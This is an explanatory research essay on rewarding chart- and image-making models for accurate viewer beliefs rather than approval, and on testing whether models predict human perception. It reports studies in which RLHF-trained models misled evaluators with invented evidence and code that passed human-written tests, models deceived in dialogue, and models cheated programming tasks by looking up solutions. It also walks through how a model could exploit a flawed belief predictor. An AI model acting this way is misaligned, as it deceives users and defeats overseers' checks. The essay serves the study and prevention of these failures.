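After training, the reading models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow. One of its wrong programs passed every test the human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

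Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since made serious criticisms of the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. Because the language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, the language model had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

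Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to depend on the model or other details as well as on the missing text. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people.

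The programming result seems more reliable. Software had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Wen's team replied on the forum that cutting long inputs is common, and that withholding the passage simulates a person with no time to check it.

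The 24-point rise is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. But a judge that scores a chart from a screenshot, without the data, has the same flaw as a reward model without the passage. It can reward a chart for looking convincing without being able to check whether the chart is right.

The critics accept the general danger and say it has already occurred in products trained on user feedback. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* that models trained with RLHF still deceived at an average rate of 43% in simulated conversations. This shows that RLHF doesn't remove deception, but not that RLHF causes it.

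### Using a model of vision to influence people

Images, like words, can sway a judge. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes Google DeepMind experiments on pictures altered to fool a neural network. A program might slightly change a photograph of a vase so that the network classifies it as a cat, and make another version that the network classifies as a truck.

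The team showed people both versions and asked which was more cat-like. Both still looked like a vase, and people typically felt they were guessing. But they reliably chose the "cat" version more than half the time, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

The effect was subtle, and choosing between two near-identical vases is very different from believing that one is a cat. The result matters because changes the program computed using only a network still affected people. Reinforcement learning against a perception model also searches for changes that alter a network's response. If the network resembles human vision, some of those changes will probably affect people too, in ways they can't notice or explain. Whether this helps or harms viewers depends on what the model is rewarded for.

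### Approval and accurate belief

Suppose n people look at a chart. Let aᵢ be how much person i approves of it, from 0 to 1. Let bᵢ be what that person concludes about some quantity, and t its true value. A developer could use either of these rewards:

approval reward = (1/n) Σ aᵢ

accurate-belief reward = −(1/n) Σ |bᵢ − t|

One reward scores an output by how much people like it. Another measures how far each person's conclusion is from the truth and takes the negative of the average distance, so its maximum is 0. Averaging the conclusions first would give a chart full marks if half its viewers concluded 0% and half concluded 8% when the truth was 4%.

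As an illustration with invented numbers, take a company whose sales rose from €50 million to €52 million, so t is 4%. A model draws three bar charts, one of them with a cut-off axis, and ten people say how fast they think sales grew:

| Chart | Approval reward | What people conclude | Accurate-belief reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis starts at 48 | 0.8 | Six say 4%, four say 100% | −38.4 |
| Axis starts at 0 | 0.6 | Six say 4%, four say 0% | −1.6 |
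| Axis starts at 0, with "up 4%" in large print | 0.7 | All ten say 4% | 0 |

On the first chart, the second bar is twice as tall as the first, so the four people who judge by height are each wrong by 96 points. The average error across all ten people is therefore 4 × 96 / 10 = 38.4 points. People like this chart best because it looks dramatic.

If training compares each chart's reward with the group's average, as in ReLook, the approval reward makes charts with a cut-off axis more likely, because the chart with the cut-off axis scores 0.1 above average. The accurate-belief reward teaches the model to avoid cutting off the axis, because that chart scores 25.1 points below average while the other two score 11.7 and 13.3 points above.

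A developer who wants charts to be attractive as well could extend ReLook's zero rule. The model would earn the approval reward if people's average error stayed below a limit, and zero otherwise. With a limit of 5 points, the model would earn 0, 0.6 and 0.7 for the three charts.

### What the accurate-belief reward needs

The first requirement is a known correct answer. For a chart, the answer is in the data table, and for a checkout page, it is the total the shopper will pay. When an agent submits a picture in place of a screenshot, its record of actions shows what happened. But there is no correct answer to whether a page is beautiful, so approval is the sensible target there. The developer also has to choose which questions to ask, since people might judge sales growth correctly from a chart and still wrongly conclude that the company makes a profit.

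The second requirement is a reliable prediction of what people will believe. Nobody can ask ten people about every chart in a training run, so a model has to estimate the bᵢ. Two existing systems come close, but both use a model as the reader instead of a person.

In *CharTide*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code that reproduces a chart. A separate vision-language model, kept fixed during training, answered questions about the copy's title, legend and trends. The reward was the share of questions it answered correctly, plus a term for the copy's visual similarity to the original. This training raised one model's overall resemblance score from 86.4 to 91.6 out of 100.

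To reduce noise, the team kept only charts for which a VLM had correctly answered at least nine of ten questions about the original. This filter is reasonable for training a model to copy charts, but it removes the charts the VLM misread, which a developer would need to learn about misreading. In the sales illustration, a VLM that read the numbers 50 and 52 would answer correctly for all three charts, so the reward wouldn't distinguish the misleading chart from the others.

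Abdulhai and colleagues applied the idea to conversation. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. After each of the seller's messages, a model estimates what the buyer now believes about features such as the house's size, and the team measures how far those beliefs are from the truth. This measure accounts for sellers who mislead without stating a falsehood, and it matched people's judgements of deception better than existing measures did. Training with it reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-trained models. But the buyer was also a model and was not prompted to be suspicious, and real buyers may trust a seller less.

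### When the prediction is wrong

A model can exploit errors in predicted beliefs just as it can exploit a careless judge. Suppose the predictor assumes that everyone reads every word on a chart. The model can then keep the axis that starts at 48 and add "sales rose 4%" in tiny print. The predictor estimates that all ten people will conclude 4%, so the chart gets the maximum reward of 0. But the four people who judge by the bars conclude 100%, so the true reward is still −38.4. The chart would also pass the zero rule and win with an approval of 0.8.

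The opposite mistake can lead a model to draw a misleading chart. Suppose the true growth is 4%, and the predictor wrongly predicts that people will see only half the growth that the bars show. An accurate chart then gets a predicted belief of 2% and a reward of −2. The model can get the full reward by drawing 8% growth, which brings the predicted belief to 4%, but anyone who reads those bars correctly will overestimate growth by 4 percentage points.

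The training record would show success in both cases, because it contains only predicted beliefs. To find and fix the fault, developers have to regularly show the model's latest charts to people who haven't seen the data, ask what they conclude, and retrain the predictor where it was wrong. A single check before training isn't enough, because the model may not have learned to use tiny print yet.

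The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. On programming tasks, they kept updating a monitor as the model found new ways to cheat, such as looking up the published solution. Across three tests, the average share of tasks passed with such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. These shortcuts left traces in the model's commands, but a misleading chart may leave no trace except in what people believe after seeing it, so this kind of monitor can't replace asking them.

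## How to test whether a model predicts what people see

The direct way to test whether a model predicts what people see is to ask the model and people the same questions about the same images and compare their answers. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) does this for charts, on a larger scale than most studies. Its test suite, CHART-6, pairs charts with questions in 851 items drawn from six existing tests. Five are tests for people, including VLAT, the standard test of ordinary chart reading, and CALVI. The sixth is a sample from ChartQA, a benchmark for models.

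The human answers came from studies with 3,956 participants in total. Eight models, all now old, answered every item ten times, and GPT-4V did best. Depending on the model, 17% to 68% of answers were in an unusable format, so the team calculated the results both with and without them.

The team then compared GPT-4V with people at several levels of detail. Across task types, such as finding a value or judging a trend, the ones that were hard for people were largely hard for GPT-4V too (a correlation of 0.94, from only six data points). Across chart types, the correlation was 0.40 and not statistically significant. The table shows the item-by-item comparison, with unusable answers counted as wrong. The ceiling is roughly the best correlation a model could reach, given the noise in the human answers.

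| Test | Items | Correlation between GPT-4V and people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGR (basic graph reading) | 13 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| VLAT | 53 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CALVI | 60 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| HOLF (bar charts) | 384 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| HOLF-Multi (bar, line and scatter charts) | 216 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| ChartQA sample | 125 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

GPT-4V made more errors than people on most of the tests, and its errors were in different places, so a designer who used them to find the charts that people misread would have missed many of those charts.

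Newer models also seem to make unusual errors. In the tests by Seto and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro never correctly answered a question about the extreme value in a stacked area chart, although 97% of people had answered the original version correctly. On another question about that type of chart, people scored 20% and all three models scored 100%. But the team had rewritten the charts and questions, and no people answered the new versions, so the first question might have been a bad one.

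### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose a model is right on 90% of the items and a person is right on 60%. They agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%, so they will agree on 58% by chance.

A tester who observes 62% agreement has found only 4 points more than chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of chance-corrected agreement, divides this gain by the largest gain that was possible in principle:

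κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here it is (0.62 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.10, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used kappa in this way to compare image-recognition networks with people, and called the result error consistency. It measures whether two observers fail on the same images, which they may not do even if they are equally accurate. The networks' consistency with people was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other.

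Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that error consistency can't be high when the model's accuracy and the person's differ a lot. In the example, the model and the person can both be right on at most 60% of the items and both wrong on at most 10%, so they can agree on at most 70%. The highest possible kappa is then (0.70 − 0.58)/0.42, or about 0.29. Compared with that maximum, the 0.10 looks a little better.

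If one observer makes no errors, kappa is always 0, no matter how many errors the other makes. This is a growing problem for tests of strong models. A model that reads every chart correctly has no errors to compare with people's, so a tester has to ask it directly to predict people's answers.

Kappa is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%. They also added such intervals to Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by their error consistency with people. The intervals showed that any of the top ten networks could have been second best.

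Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they are different. One reader of a chart with an inverted axis may think deaths fell, while another misreads the year. A designer needs to know which mistake people will make, so kappa calculated on the answers themselves is better for misleading charts.

### Item difficulty and the human ceiling

For each item, CHART-6 calculates the share of people who answered correctly and the share of the model's ten attempts that were correct, then correlates the two across items. This uses more of the human data than a comparison of right and wrong answers, because it distinguishes a chart that 5% of people misread from one that 45% misread.

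Correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall, though. Suppose 10%, 20% and 40% of people misread three charts, and a model predicts 1%, 2% and 4%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but a designer who relied on those predictions would think all three charts were safe. A tester should also report the average difference between the predicted and actual shares.

To estimate the ceiling, Verma and colleagues randomly split the participants into two halves and correlated the halves' results. Each half is noisier than the full group, so they applied a standard correction. If the halves correlate at r, the estimate for the full group is

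2r / (1 + r).

Halves that correlate at 0.80 give 1.6/1.8 = 0.89, the ceiling for two of the tests. (A model that knew the true averages could do slightly better, at √0.89 = 0.94, because its own predictions would contain no sampling noise.)

The ceiling can be near 1 even when people disagree with each other. More than 1,000 people took VLAT, so the share who got each item right is very stable. Predicting one person's answer is much harder. If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, a model that knows nothing about the individual can't be right more than 60% of the time. A good model may look poor if the tester doesn't use the ceiling that fits the task.

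### What a sound test needs

People and the model must answer questions about the same images. Otherwise, as with the rewritten stacked area chart, nobody can tell whether the model is unusual or the question is faulty.

Control images show whether the misleading feature caused the errors. If people misread a chart just as often after the designer restores the axis, the axis didn't cause the errors. A second kind of control contains a harmless change. In some versions of the charts in *LegendBench*, a test of how models use chart legends, the legend looks different but means the same thing, so a model's answer should stay the same. In others, the colours stand for different series, so the answer should change. Models were considerably better at keeping an answer than at changing it. A test with only harmless changes would have made them look more reliable than they were.

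The images also have to be new, or a model may answer from memory. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on VLAT, a visualization literacy test with roughly realistic data, and on a version with random data. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5's score fell from 80.1% on VLAT to 66.2% on the random-data version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 99.7% to 93.3%.

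Such a fall could mean that the model misread the new chart, or that it read the chart correctly but trusted its own knowledge instead. To tell these apart, the team wrote 48 questions about charts that contradict well-known facts. One chart of the planets swaps the sizes of Mars and Jupiter, so the largest planet on the chart is Mars, but a model answering from memory would say "Jupiter".

The test included two controls. One replaced the names on the chart with neutral labels, to check whether the model could read the chart. The other presented the question without a chart, to check what the model would answer from memory. Most of the models tended to follow the chart, but a minority tended to answer from memory. The 30 people who took the test overwhelmingly followed the chart. A model that answers from memory could wrongly predict that people who see a false chart will end up believing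 the truth.

Questions about fact and questions about appearance need different wording, for the reasons the illusion studies showed. Asking different people is also safer, because someone who has just said which line looks longer will suspect a trick when asked which line really is longer.

Viewing time and image size can change people's answers. Geirhos and colleagues used data from people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, at 224 by 224 pixels. Participants in Long's study of cut-off axes and in DecoyBench had no time limit. Neither group represents well an audience that sees a slide for five seconds from the back of a room. The tester should test people under the real viewing conditions and describe those conditions to the model, which otherwise lacks the information about whose perception to predict.

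The viewers should vary as well. If one man in twelve has trouble telling red from green, a sample of 50 men and 50 women will include only about four such men. Even if a chart is unreadable to all four, the overall error rate rises by only four points. A tester has to recruit people with colour-vision deficiency as a separate group and report that group's results on their own. The same goes for people with little practice in reading charts, who may be rare among those who sign up for online studies.

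### Predicting the spread of answers

A model can predict the majority's answer to every question and still be of little use. Suppose that 55% of people read a chart correctly, 40% are misled by its cut-off axis and 5% make some other error. A model that predicts only the majority's answer would predict the correct reading and give no warning about the axis.

To test for this, a tester can ask the model what share of people will choose each answer. If p is the predicted share and h the actual one, a simple measure of the error is

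distance = ½ Σ |p − h|,

added up over the possible answers. A prediction that everyone will be right has a distance of ½ × (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.05) = 0.45 on this chart. A prediction of 60%, 30% and 10% has a distance of only 0.10, though both name the same majority.

Having a model play readers of different abilities did a poor job of reproducing the spread in real people's scores in a recent test. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (Panda, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the VLAT questions in three roles: a person who rarely sees charts, one with moderate experience, and one who works with charts professionally. The novice and the professional both got 75% right on chart images. Real people had averaged about 65%, and the weakest sixth had got no more than about half right.

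The roles also made the model's pattern of errors less like people's. The correlation between how hard the items were for Claude and how hard they were for people was 0.44 without a role, and between 0.23 and 0.31 with the roles. The questions that separated the simulated novice from the simulated professional weren't the ones that separate weak human readers from strong ones, and the answers varied less than people's do. Panda tested only one model, with ten answers per role and question, so other models may do better. But prompting this model to act like a weaker reader evidently didn't suppress its skill at reading charts. Panda also advises against using simulated readers to assess designs for people with visual impairments.

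### What judge models miss

Recruiting people for every test is expensive, so developers often use a judge model instead. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such judges miss planted flaws.

The FOCUS benchmark started with 600 tasks in which a model writes about an image and 750 in which it makes an image from a description. Gemini models produced a good answer to each, and people checked it. A Gemini model then planted a specific error. In a text, for example, it might change a dalmatian to a labrador. In a picture, it might make a shadow point towards the light or misspell a shop sign as "COEFEE". People compared each altered version with the original and sorted the changes into subtle but real errors, harmless changes and errors too obvious to be useful. The resulting benchmark has more than 4,000 altered versions.

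Four judges then scored the outputs: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. The table shows the range across the four:

| How the judge worked | Errors missed in text about images | Errors missed in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Scored one output at a time | 32% to 44% | 46% to 55% |
| Scored one at a time on listed criteria | 25% to 33% | 33% to 47% |
| Scored an output against a good reference | 15% to 22% | 22% to 30% |
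| Compared two outputs | 13% to 23% | 32% to 36% |
| Compared two outputs on listed criteria | 12% to 16% | 18% to 26% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a "miss" means something different in each method. A judge scoring single outputs missed an error if its score stayed the same, while a judge comparing two outputs missed an error if it failed to choose the good version in both orders. Still, a judge that gave each picture a single score, as many do in training, missed about half of the planted errors.

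When the judges compared two versions that differed by a harmless change, they treated them as equally good in only 11% to 35% of cases, so a preference for one version is weak evidence that the other has a flaw. There may also be no good version to compare with, such as when a model has just drawn a chart and has no other version of it.

Judges sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score, mostly when they scored single outputs. A developer who reads the explanations can recover only a few of the missed errors. More reasoning didn't reliably help and sometimes made the results worse.

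FOCUS tests whether judges notice errors, not whether they can predict which errors viewers will notice. The people who checked the errors saw the original beside the altered version. A casual viewer might not notice the shadow at all, and a judge that missed it too would have predicted that viewer's perception correctly despite missing a real error. Khan and colleagues recommend adding human review for fine visual detail. In a test of perception, the answers themselves have to come from people rather than a judge model, because human answers are what the model is meant to predict.

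### A test for a model that checks its own work

The following steps test whether a model that makes charts, pages or pictures can predict which of them will mislead people. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Give the model ordinary requests that don't mention perception, and render what it makes. Include some requests that invite trouble, such as a bar chart of values that differ by only 4%. Keep the data, so that every factual question has a known answer.

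2. Make a control version of each output. For a bar chart with a cut-off axis, start the axis at zero. For some outputs, add a version with a harmless change, such as a different font.

3. Write a question about the main conclusion a viewer should draw. Offer the correct answer, the likely misreading, another wrong answer and "can't tell". Write any question about appearance separately, and put it to other people.

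4. Before collecting human answers, ask the model what share of a particular audience will choose each answer after a given viewing time, and whether it would issue a warning. Do this in a new session, once with only the screenshot and once with the code as well. If the predictions are worse with the code, the model may be assuming that viewers know what it knows.

5. Show the outputs to people who haven't seen the data, at the real size and for the real length of time. Each person should see only one version of an output, since the control would give the fault away. With 100 outputs, two versions of each and 100 answers per version, this takes 20,000 answers, or 1,000 people who answer 20 questions each. Groups such as people with colour-vision deficiency need samples of their own.

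6. Decide in advance what counts as misleading. One possible rule is that the misreading must be at least 10 percentage points more common than on the control. If 40 of 100 people misread a chart and 5 of 100 misread its control, the difference is 35 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 46. Outputs close to the limit need more people, because a difference of 10 points between groups of 100 can easily be chance.

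7. Report how many misleading outputs the model failed to flag and how many sound ones it flagged. Accuracy alone won't do, because a model that never warns anyone scores well if few outputs are misleading. Compare the predicted shares with a baseline that assumes everyone reads the data correctly, and with how well one half of the participants predicts the other half.

8. Let the model revise the outputs it flagged, and show the revisions to new people. Score the warnings and the revisions separately, since the models in AUV-Bench often repaired pages whose faults they had misdiagnosed.
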